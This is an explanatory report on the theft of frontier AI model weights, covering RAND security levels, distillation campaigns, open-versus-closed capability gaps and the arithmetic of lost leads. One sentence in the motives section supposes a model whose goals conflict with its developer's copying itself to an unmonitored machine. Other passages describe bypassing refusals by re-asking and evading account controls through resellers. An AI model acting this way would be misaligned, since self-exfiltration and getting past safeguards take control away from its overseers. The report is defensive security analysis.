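# What the theft of frontier AI model weights would change: proliferation, races and agreements

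## What are model weights, and has a frontier model been stolen?

Once trained, an AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is a set of computer files. The most valuable files hold the model's weights, the numbers it learned during training. The weights and the code that runs them make up the working system. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models on servers they control and sell access to the models' answers. Anyone who copied the files could run the model without the company's permission. Security researchers, and lately members of the US Congress, worry that a foreign intelligence service or a criminal group will steal the weights. They disagree about how a theft would affect the top developers' lead, the misuse of AI and the balance of power between states.

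Nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a leading closed model, so claims about the consequences rest mostly on indirect evidence: measured gaps between AI models, related leaks, the history of espionage, formal models and wargames.

### Why so expensive a thing fits on a few disks

A language model is a very long chain of multiplications and additions. It converts text into numbers, multiplies them by its weights in layer after layer, and produces a probability for each possible next fragment of a word. The weights start out more or less random, and training repeatedly adjusts them to make the predictions a little better.

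Training a model's weights is expensive. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, estimated that the computing behind OpenAI's GPT-4 would take a single AI chip thousands of years. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Both models are now several generations old.

The files contain only the result of that work. A model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes if each weight is stored in two bytes, a common format, and that fits on a portable drive. Rounding each weight to one byte halves the size. RAND likewise estimated that GPT-4's files were in the terabytes. Two terabytes take about four and a half hours to transfer over a connection of one gigabit per second. The thief then needs chips to run the model and a description of its architecture, the layout the weights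 fit into. RAND notes that an attacker might infer the architecture from the weights.

Two terabytes is still much larger than a password or a page of source code, and a defender who watches outgoing traffic has a chance of catching the transfer. One of the stronger defences RAND lists is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. At one megabit per second, copying out two terabytes would take about six months. The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly over this idea. Some thought it extremely useful and nearly free of side effects, while others thought it useless against a good attacker and ruinous for ordinary customers.

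The theft of model weights can be hard to notice because the thief takes a copy, so the developer still has the weights and its service runs as before. The only traces are in the access logs and network records, if the intruder left them intact. Developers also usually have more than one copy to protect. RAND counts five settings in which a developer has to protect a model: training, research, internal deployment (the company's own use of the model), the public service, and installations where another organisation runs the model itself. An intruder needs to reach only one forgotten, less guarded copy in any of these settings.

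### Four things that people call theft

In the strict sense, weight theft means copying a closed model's weights without the developer's consent, by breaking in or through an insider. Politicians and journalists also use "theft" and "extraction" for at least three other acts, each of which gives the taker something different.

A spy may go after algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods, code and know-how behind a model, often called its recipe. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to RAND's work on weights, says that some of the most valuable ideas are tiny. Its example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind current language models, which could leak through an overheard phone call. A recipe is harder to guard than weights because it sits in people's heads, laptops and chat messages. It is also harder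 to use, since the thief still needs chips, data and engineers to train a model with it, while stolen weights work at once. The paper also notes that weights can reveal some of the methods that produced them.

In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. The developer never accesses the stronger model's weight files, and the result is a different model that imitates the first. The House Select Committee on the CCP acknowledges in *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* that this can be legitimate. The dispute is about distillation through fraudulent accounts and disguised connections. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of this in February 2026, according to Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026), and US security agencies accused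 six in September, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Some of the confusion between distillation and weight theft arose because RAND included distillation in its list of attacks, which was meant to cover imitating weights as well as copying them.

Account theft means logging in with another customer's password or signing up under a false name. The model still runs on the developer's machines, so the developer's safeguards (trained refusals, filters, monitoring and account controls) still apply, and the developer can close the account. The intruder gets only the model's answers, not its weights. Distillers often collect answers this way.

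Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. A person who downloads an open-weight model has what a weight thief has, a private copy that no one can recall. But the developer chose to publish it and could first judge whether it was safe to release. Once the weights are public, as RAND observes, there is no value in guarding particular copies. In a joint report of 20 November on Chinese AI, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy. A closed model is worth stealing only to the extent that it is better than the models available for free.

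### How well developers guard their weights

The usual scale for the security of model weights comes from RAND, which sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and skill. It collected 38 ways of getting at weights, from unpatched software to bribery to armed break-in, and asked about thirty experts, including security staff at leading AI companies and government specialists, how feasible each would be for each class. It used their ratings and further advice to define five matching security levels, SL1 to SL5. Because there were hardly any attacks on AI weights to study, the scale is based on expert judgement and on known attacks against other kinds of target. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the definitions unchanged in 2026.

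| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Size of one operation | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers acting opportunistically | One person, several weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten people, several months | $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, one year | $10 million |
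| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion |

The budgets cover a single operation and exclude what the attacker already owns. That omission is large for an intelligence agency, which may hold a stock of undisclosed software flaws that it found for other purposes and can reuse at little cost. Insiders fit awkwardly in SL3 because they have far less money than a crime syndicate but already work inside the organization.

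Each level includes the measures of the levels below. At SL2, the developer stores encrypted weights only on servers, never on laptops, and brings in outside reviewers. SL3 is the first level to account for disloyal employees. Staff can reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard, and the developer reduces the number of people with access. SL4 moves the critical protections from software into hardware and bans unauthorised devices. SL5 keeps the weights on a completely isolated network except when they are in production use, and it requires eight independent layers of defence, compared with four at SL4 and two at SL3.

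The experts RAND consulted agreed less about the higher security levels. Some said that SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others said that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Their disagreement means the report doesn't support treating "SL4" or "SL5" as precise engineering standards.

Another problem is that RAND defines SL1 to SL4 as systems that can "likely" thwart their class of attacker, but gives no probability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of the safety policies that developers publish, criticises this omission. The probability matters because attackers try more than once. If a defence stops 97 attempts in 100, the chance that at least one of twenty independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46 per cent. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 SL4-class operations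 a year, though not all against AI companies.

The 2024 RAND study defines security levels but does not rate individual companies against them. It reported that many organisations already had much of the lower levels in place and that SL5 was "currently not possible". Confidential computing, which protects data even while a chip is processing it, was not yet ready for production, though RAND recommended it for SL4. These findings describe the situation in mid-2024 and are now out of date.

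Newer statements give little evidence of how secure developers are. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the two lowest levels, that companies could probably begin on the third today, and that the top two might need government help. Their levels are for protecting recipes, but they build on the ones for weights. One developer's policy, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, aims for security "generally aligned with RAND SL 2" against several kinds of misuse, but this target tells outsiders little about what the company has achieved. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a design for purpose-built facilities at SL5, the highest level, with data links that work in one direction only.

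A fair guess from this evidence is that a typical leading developer meets SL2 and part of SL3. No independent audit of a leading developer against the scale appears to be public, and companies have good reasons not to describe their defences in detail. If the guess is roughly right, a foreign intelligence agency could get in with an ordinary effort.

### The public record

The International AI Safety Report 2026, a research review by an international group of experts, found no confirmed and publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025.

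RAND counts at least one case, "and arguably two", in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked and could not be recovered. It cites a Meta language model that appeared online in March 2023 and a leak that the chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed in January 2024. Press coverage described the Mistral model as close to GPT-4 in performance, so it was presumably somewhat behind the frontier, which may be why RAND hedged. Neither leak is a known case of a state taking the weights of a leading closed model.

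In April 2026 senators wrote to the heads of nine AI companies. According to Senator Banks's office (2026), the letter asked whether the companies could prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models, and whether they had policies for telling the government about security threats. Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) adds that the senators asked how many Chinese nationals had privileged access to weights, and set a deadline of 20 May. Any answers do not seem to be public.

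On 30 September, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition with China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company). He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain access to their weights, and on the defences in place. The Reuters journalist Alexandra Alper, who saw the letters, reports in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that Khanna predicted a theft by China could wipe out the American lead in AI with a single click, and a theft by a hostile group outside any government could endanger all of humanity.

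The companies did not immediately comment to Reuters, and the press page of the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats showed no announcement of replies as of 24 October. Alper also wrote that few cases of stolen weights are known, which is looser than "none confirmed". The older leaks probably explain the difference.

There was no confirmed case in November either. The five headline findings of the joint report involving the House Homeland Security Committee include a claim that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities "extracted from American models", but no allegation that weights were copied. The report also has a classified annex.

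How much comfort should anyone take from this silence? That depends on how likely a theft would be to come out. Suppose an observer starts with a 30 per cent belief that some state has already copied a leading model. If nine thefts in ten became public, hearing nothing would cut that belief to about 4 per cent. If only two in ten did, it would fall to about 26 per cent, which is hardly a change. (The numbers are for illustration; nobody has measured either rate.)

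For a theft to become public, someone has to detect it, work out what the intruder took, and decide to disclose it. RAND reports that most intrusions by advanced groups last for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. These experts cannot show their evidence, but companies and governments do have reasons to keep thefts secret. A company that admits a theft alarms its customers and investors, and a government that learns of one through its own spying may prefer to protect the source.

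Still, the lack of any public report of a theft is good evidence that nobody has posted a current leading model's weights online. A thief who wanted attention, or wanted to hurt the developer, would post them, and everyone would see them within hours. AI companies also sometimes disclose embarrassing failures. Alper notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported that their own AI agents broke into outside systems. But the lack of reports is much weaker evidence that no intelligence service has copied a model and kept it to itself.

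## What does a thief gain from weights alone?

An intelligence service that has copied a leading model can use it as soon as it has the chips to run it. The service's other resources and the models it could have obtained without stealing determine whether the copy also helps it build better models and whether the theft was worth the effort.

### Weights, recipes, data, chips and people

A frontier developer has five things that a rival might want: the weights, the algorithmic secrets, the training data, the chips and the staff.

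A thief with the weights can run the model and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on chosen examples so that it gets better at a task or stops refusing certain requests. The thief can also distil the model into one of its own more freely than any customer could, since nobody can close its account or hide the model's reasoning from it. From the files alone, the thief can learn the architecture but not how to train the next model, because they contain no record of which data the developer used, how it rewarded good answers during training, or which experiments failed.

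A thief who takes only the weights does not get the methods used to train the model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues credit stolen methods with a "generative advantage", because a developer can apply them to one model after another. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. A spy who stole this method before its publication would have had no model to run, but could have improved every language model his side trained afterwards.

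By one estimate, the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a recipe one year ahead of the thief's own would help as much as having nearly three times as many chips (2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8). But a single stolen trick would be only a small part of a year's progress, and some tricks lose their value within weeks because other developers find them independently.

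Training data is useful only to someone who also has a training recipe and chips. The most valuable data is what rivals can't easily collect, such as worked solutions to hard problems and feedback from paying customers. A thief who copies a dataset doesn't get the customers who keep adding to it.

Chips determine how many experiments a developer can try, how large a model it can train and how many copies it can run. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI. Good methods make up for some of that difference, but it is easy to exaggerate how much. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on the final training run of its V3 model. As Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, that figure left out the earlier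 research, and analysts put the company's spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

Skilled staff turn the other ingredients into a working model. They know much of the recipe, including what doesn't work, so a rival can learn it by hiring them or recruiting them as spies.

RAND bases its case that recipes are harder to contain than weights on a May 2025 workshop with twenty experts and follow-up interviews. The experts rated human spying and careless staff as highly feasible routes for every class of attacker. RAND thinks that completely isolating ideas may be infeasible. Its highest level of protection for recipes includes travel restrictions and on-site living quarters. The experts mostly agreed that such measures would be costly but disagreed about whether they were worth it. Only one of the twenty had expertise in AI research, and RAND did not try to estimate the value of stealing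 any particular idea.

RAND suggests that a developer might reasonably protect its weights at SL4 and its recipe only at SL2 if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights. That seems sensible against a criminal gang, which couldn't train a frontier model even with the recipe. But it leaves the recipe less protected against a state with its own AI industry, for which the recipe would stay valuable longer than the weights.

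### Why steal weights?

In the blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee goes through seven possible motives and doubts several of them. He says he wrote it hastily, and it cites no actual thefts, but it is a useful checklist.

A thief might want to sell access to the stolen model. Banerjee thinks this would fail because a state such as Russia lacks the chips and scale to compete with OpenAI on price. If the thief offered a model that OpenAI had not yet released, OpenAI could win the customers back by releasing its own best model. The developer could also prove the theft by training the model to react to a secret passphrase, then typing the phrase into the suspect service. The argument about price is weaker in China, where Anthropic does not sell its Claude models. A thief there would not have to compete with the original, but would still have to compete with cheap Chinese models.

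Banerjee also expects a thief to learn little about AI research from the weights, unless the developer trained the model on internal documents or the model keeps learning while staff use it. In those cases, the weights may contain some of the company's secrets, which the thief could extract by questioning the model. One reader of the post doubted that current models have been trained on such documents. Banerjee also thinks that anyone able to steal the weights has probably taken many of the algorithmic secrets too. If he is right, a theft of weights alone would be unusual, and estimates of what a thief gains are too low if they assume that only the weights were stolen.

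Misuse is a more convincing motive. A thief can train away the model's refusals and use it for mass surveillance or weapons development. But anyone can already do this with an open-weight model, if it is capable enough for their purpose. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute reports that DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks, but testers got past the refusals by asking again.

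A thief might also sell the files to another state. Banerjee guesses that a buyer might pay $100 million or more, but he isn't sure the weights would be worth that much. The buyer would have the same trouble making money from the model or learning from it, and could download, for free, a model only a few months behind it.

Early access to an unreleased model is the strongest motive on the list. Banerjee imagines OpenAI internally using a future model that speeds up its AI research fivefold. A country that stole the model could speed up its own research and perhaps overtake the leader. No open-weight model could replace it, and the thief couldn't distil it without access. However, the fivefold figure is hypothetical, and a thief with fewer chips for experiments might get a smaller boost.

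The remaining two motives are ideology and the model's own goals. Activists might publish the weights because they believe AI should be open, though Banerjee considers this very unlikely. A model whose goals conflict with its developer's might also copy itself to a machine where nobody monitors it.

### The marginal value of theft

Free open-weight models are only one of the substitutes for a stolen model. For anyone who wants to use the model, the marginal value of theft depends on the best substitute of any kind:

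marginal value = capability of the stolen model − capability of the best model the thief could build, download or distil

The value therefore depends on the thief. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it gave OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 a score of 158.2 and Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, 151.6. A gang with no model of its own would have gained 6.6 points by stealing GPT-5.5. A state with a secret model that scored 155 would have gained 3.2. (The 155 is invented for illustration.)

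Outsiders can only guess at what a state could build for itself. Around June 2026 David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, put the American lead over China at six to nine months, while Stanford's AI Index Report suggested that Chinese models had largely closed the gap in quality. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reports both views and quotes Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, who thinks China may well have very good models that it keeps private. If he is right, China would gain less from a theft than the public comparisons suggest.

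The open-weight models a thief could download are easier to measure. Epoch's index and AISI's hacking tests both give estimates of how far these models trail closed ones. *How far behind are open models* (2026), from the team behind the AI benchmark WeirdML, compares results on 17 benchmarks, eight of which keep their questions private. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a more recent figure for cyber skills.

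| Source | What it tested | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index | Best available each day, January to May | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | 70 short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | 70 short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
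| *How far behind are open models* | Nine public benchmarks | First to reach each score | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Eight private benchmarks | First to reach each score | 8–10 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

Epoch's estimate that open-weight models lag closed ones by an average of four months uses a generous definition of catching up. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading closed model had no statistically significant lead over it. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag grew to six months.

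On AISI's short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. The Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, four months after the other two came out. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025. The main long test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about twenty hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5 on that test. AISI treats the long-test result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests, and the simulated networks had no active defenders.

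Open-weight models were also cheaper to use. At list prices, one long run cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A thief with a fixed budget might get more done by running a weaker model many times.

The studies don't agree on whether the gap is growing. AISI measured a cyber gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, and a smaller one in its later results. Epoch found that the general lag averaged three months between January 2023 and October 2025, then rose slightly. The WeirdML team found that the gap was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since.

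### Why benchmark gaps can mislead

The difference between results on public and private benchmarks suggests that developers of open-weight models tune them for the public tests, or accidentally train on some of the questions. If so, public results make these models look closer to the frontier than they are. The WeirdML team suspects that the gap between open-weight models and the frontier is even larger in real work, because the big closed developers have more varied data and more business customers, but it calls this speculation.

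The measured gap may also be too small because Epoch can score only models with enough published results, and leading companies sometimes hold back their best models. A thief inside a company's network could take one of these, and the published figures would then be closer to a minimum for the gap.

Other errors make the gap look too large. Testers who want to keep their questions private often run Chinese open-weight models through outside hosting companies, whose faulty set-ups can lower the scores. Some private benchmarks were not fully private. OpenAI, for example, had access to FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, which may have raised its models' scores. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it did not try to maximise their performance.

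An average can also hide differences between tasks that matter to a particular thief. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) argues that GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. A thief who wants help with ordinary programming would therefore gain little, while one who wants to break into well-defended systems might gain a lot. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model for cyber work at its release, but still "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. This fits AISI's results, because closed models had improved sharply since February.

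All these figures also give the age of the closed models that open-weight models have now matched, but a thief who takes today's best model wants to know how long it will stay ahead. AISI says its results cannot predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that it saw in April 2026 from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch's October figure of six to seven months may be a sign that open-weight models are taking longer to match those jumps, though Epoch and AISI use different tests.

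### Distillation as a substitute

A developer that wants more than the open-weight models offer can also distil a closed one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three campaigns that drew over 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributes more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The companies bought access through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' questions with those of ordinary customers.

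The distillers mostly wanted Claude's skills in coding, reasoning and using software tools. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer. In others, it had Claude grade answers so that the grades could guide another model's training. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A company that can start distilling a model so soon after its release has much less reason to steal its weights.

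OpenAI and Google made similar complaints the same month. OpenAI told a House committee that Chinese companies were using unauthorised resellers to get round its controls, and Google described one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports both complaints and notes that American developers face similar accusations over their own training data. In 2025, for example, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books.

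The US government has taken the developers' side. In April, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, promised in a memo to share intelligence with American companies and look for ways to act against those responsible, according to The Decoder's *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American AI*. The National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA made the September accusations, Townsend (2026) reported in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*.

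It is harder to say how much the distillers gained. Anthropic claims that the rapid progress of these Chinese developers depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. But Anthropic competes with them, and it uses the claim to argue for chip export controls it already supports. The number of answers taken gives a rough idea of the gain. If each answer ran to 2,000 tokens (word fragments), 16 million answers would come to 32 billion tokens, while developers train large models on trillions. Distillation on this scale could improve a capable model's reasoning and coding, but it couldn't replace the training that made the model capable. The distiller still needs its own chips, data and engineers for that training.

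Distillation also copies a model unevenly. The Kratsios memo claims only that distilled models match American ones on "select benchmarks". A distiller learns from the answers it gets, so it misses skills it never asks about and reasoning that the developer hides. It also gets no good examples of anything the model refuses to do. This may be why Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at exploiting software flaws in a joint test by AISI and CAISI, though it beat GLM-5.2. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible explanation. A thief with the weights would also have the skills the model refuses to use, and could train the refusals away.

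## How much of a developer's lead would a theft erase?

People usually measure a developer's advantage over a rival in months, but they can mean two things. The lead is how many months ago the leader had the capability that the follower has now. Catch-up time is how many months the leader could pause before the follower caught up. The two are equal if both sides improve at the same pace. If the leader improves twice as fast as the follower, a four-month lead gives a catch-up time of eight months.

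Most published figures measure leads rather than catch-up time. In April 2026, for instance, DeepSeek said its newly released V4 model was three to six months behind the leading models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Catch-up time is harder to estimate because it also depends on how fast the follower will improve. But it is a better measure of a theft's value, because a thief saves the months it would have spent building an equally good model itself.

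### What a single copy saves

No confirmed theft exists to study, so the best available way to estimate the lost lead is simple arithmetic. This example is hypothetical and assumes that both sides improve at the same pace. The follower is L months behind the leader's best released model, and the leader's internal model is r months ahead of that release. The follower needs d months to put stolen files to use, which includes finding chips, setting up the software and testing the result.

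time saved by stealing the released model ≈ L − d

time saved by stealing the internal model ≈ L + r − d

The delay reduces what the follower gains from the theft, because its own engineers keep improving its models in the meantime. With L = 4, r = 3 and d = 2, stealing the released model saves two months and stealing the internal one saves five.

The next table follows the same example over time. It shows how many months the follower's best model, stolen or home-made, is behind the leader's internal model.

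| Months after the theft | No theft | Released model stolen | Internal model stolen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

A stolen copy is most valuable on the day it starts running. The leader keeps improving its models, so the copy falls another month behind every month. After four months, the follower's own models are as good as a stolen copy of the leader's released model, and after seven months they match a stolen copy of its internal model.

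The follower gains nothing if setting up the stolen model takes as long as building one would have. With d = 4, stealing the released model saves no time, but stealing the internal one still saves three months. The follower also gains nothing if an equally good open-weight model comes out before the stolen one is running.

Leading developers now replace their models about every two months, which is how long this example assumes a thief would need to set one up. *Both Columns, One Vendor* (Maier, 2026) lists Anthropic's Opus releases: 4.7 on 16 April 2026, 4.8 on 28 May, 5 on 24 July and 5.5 on 22 September. The gaps are 42, 57 and 60 days. If a thief had copied Opus 4.7 on its release day and taken two months to get it running, Anthropic would already have replaced it with 4.8.

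A competitor can also catch up with a stolen model. In April 2026 Anthropic decided against a general release of Mythos Preview because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Two weeks later OpenAI publicly released GPT-5.5. R&D World found the two models roughly tied on two benchmarks, with a stronger version of GPT-5.5 ahead on a third, and Transformer described GPT-5.5 as similar to Mythos at carrying out cyberattacks, if slightly worse. Someone who had stolen Mythos would therefore have had a clear advantage over OpenAI's customers for about two weeks, although the thief would still have had no safeguards to get past after that.

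These calculations probably understate what a capable state would gain, because they assume it would only run the copy, not distil it. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion piece, argues that Chinese developers could turn a stolen internal model into smaller ones that need fewer chips. That benefit would outlast the copy's usefulness, since the follower would start its next model from a better position. Nobody has measured how many months the follower would gain.

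### One theft or many

A spy who stays inside a developer's network can take each new model as it appears. If the spy makes a copy every k months and the delay is d months, the follower stays between d and d + k months behind the leader's internal models. With a copy every three months and the same two-month delay, the follower is two to five months behind, compared with seven without theft. The leader's research then benefits the follower almost as much as it benefits the leader, and the gap returns to seven months only after someone finds the spy.

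RAND's finding that most intrusions by advanced groups last for years suggests that such long access is realistic, although few of those intrusions were against AI companies. But copying terabytes repeatedly gives the defender more chances to notice than copying them once. Banerjee thinks a thief might get only "one chance", because the developer would tighten its security afterwards, but he wouldn't be surprised if there were many. A thief who expects only one chance has a good reason to wait for a better model than the current release.

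### Why unreleased models are worth more

An unreleased model is further ahead than a released one and has fewer substitutes, because outsiders can't distil it and there is usually no open-weight model as good.

The Cipher Brief warned that the public debate was about products like ChatGPT, while the greater danger was the theft of internal models, particularly future releases still in testing and specialised models for AI research. It also warned that Chinese hackers might learn more about these models than American officials knew. In that case, the US government could misjudge the country's lead both before and after a theft.

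An internal model may also lack finished safeguards. Developers keep some versions with fewer safeguards so that they can test what a model could do if it didn't refuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes testing a "helpful-only" variant, with reduced safety training, on a simulated covert influence campaign, where it did better than Opus 5. A thief who took that variant would have less work to do to get around safeguards than one who took the public version.

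Developers don't publish how long they use their models internally before release, but a recent report provides some evidence about Anthropic. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined the company's internal data between 12 August and 29 October 2026 and published the report on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR listed three unreleased models whose training ended in July, in August or September, and in September or October. The oldest of the three had therefore been finished for at least three months. METR also listed a 2022 model that Anthropic had never released.

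Three months is a plausible but unmeasured value for r. The time one model spent waiting for release differs from its lead over what customers could buy, because Anthropic released Opus 5.5 during that wait. Still, the unreleased models seem to be ahead of the public trend. When Anthropic released its smaller Haiku 5.5 model, it estimated that its progress had sped up by a factor of 1.7. METR estimated 1.9, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure was higher because it included the newer, unreleased models.

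### Stealing a model that speeds up research

So far this section has treated a theft as a single jump forward for the follower. A stolen model that helps with AI research could also speed up the follower's later progress. If the follower's research runs m times as fast as before for T months, it gains (m − 1)T extra months of progress at the old pace. Over six months, research at 1.3 times the old pace adds 1.8 months, research at twice the pace adds six, and Banerjee's hypothetical fivefold speed-up would add 24.

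The leader is also using the model, so the theft may only stop the gap from growing, or slow its growth. Suppose the leader's research runs at twice the old pace and the follower's at the old pace. The gap then grows each year by twelve months of progress, measured at the old pace. If a stolen model raises the follower to 1.5 times the old pace, the gap still grows, but by only six months a year.

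The follower's m may also be smaller than the leader's. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models AI research as a mixture of human researchers, chips for experiments, and chips to run the AI researchers (inference compute). Stealing the weights gives a thief AI researchers as good as the leader's, but not the chips to run as many of them. According to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform alone.

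Suppose a developer spends 30 per cent of its research budget on staff, 40 per cent on chips for experiments and 30 per cent on inference compute, and that each contributes to research in proportion to its cost. A rival with equal staff and the same model, but a tenth of the chips, would have about a fifth of the developer's research capacity (0.1^0.7 ≈ 0.2). The stolen model would still speed up the rival's work, but from a much lower starting point. If the rival's main shortage is chips for experiments, having better AI models to do research would add little.

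The shares in this example are invented because the real ones are secret. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much developers spend on inference for research, and they consider the one attempt to measure how well staff can replace chips for experiments inconclusive. They cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute used for internal coding grew a hundredfold in six months. If other developers are moving in the same direction, a shortage of chips puts a thief at a growing disadvantage.

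### When would the speed-up feed itself?

Better models speed up the research that produces the next models. If this feedback loop is strong enough, progress keeps accelerating even if the developer adds no more chips or staff. Cunningham and colleagues worked out how strong it has to be, using the Epoch Capabilities Index to measure how good the models are.

Their calculation starts from effective compute, which is the amount of computing used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. Multiplying effective compute by about 2.7 has added roughly 6.5 points to a model's score. They also estimate that efficiency and research effort have grown at about the same rate, both tripling each year. So the loop sustains itself if a gain of 6.5 points makes research at least 2.7 times as productive, or about 15 per cent more productive per point.

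The real figure has probably been lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was doubtful whether AI helped engineers. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think that the staff's figure is very likely too high, but also that the effect of each point is growing, so an average since early 2025 may be too low for today's models. They don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

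The 9 per cent can also be used to estimate roughly what a thief would gain. A follower that switched from the open-weight Kimi K2.6 to a stolen GPT-5.5 would gain 6.6 points. That would make its research about 1.8 times as productive (4^(6.6/16) ≈ 1.77), so three months of work would produce 2.3 extra months of progress. This estimate is generous for a released model, because it assumes that the staff's report is accurate, that the thief has enough chips, and that the thief couldn't already use GPT-5.5 through a reseller.

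If the loop is weaker than the threshold, a stolen research model gives the follower a boost that fades as further progress gets harder. If the loop is stronger, a follower with enough chips could keep accelerating without stealing again. A developer close to the threshold could therefore lose more from a single theft than its lead in months suggests.

Repeated theft might also bring the threshold closer. In the model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), sharing improvements between organisations can make AI research as a whole self-sustaining even when no single organisation could do so alone. A spy with continuing access could in principle have the same effect, since theft also spreads improvements between organisations. But two-way exchange would do more than one-way theft, and a single stolen copy would probably do very little.

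### How much AI speeds up research today

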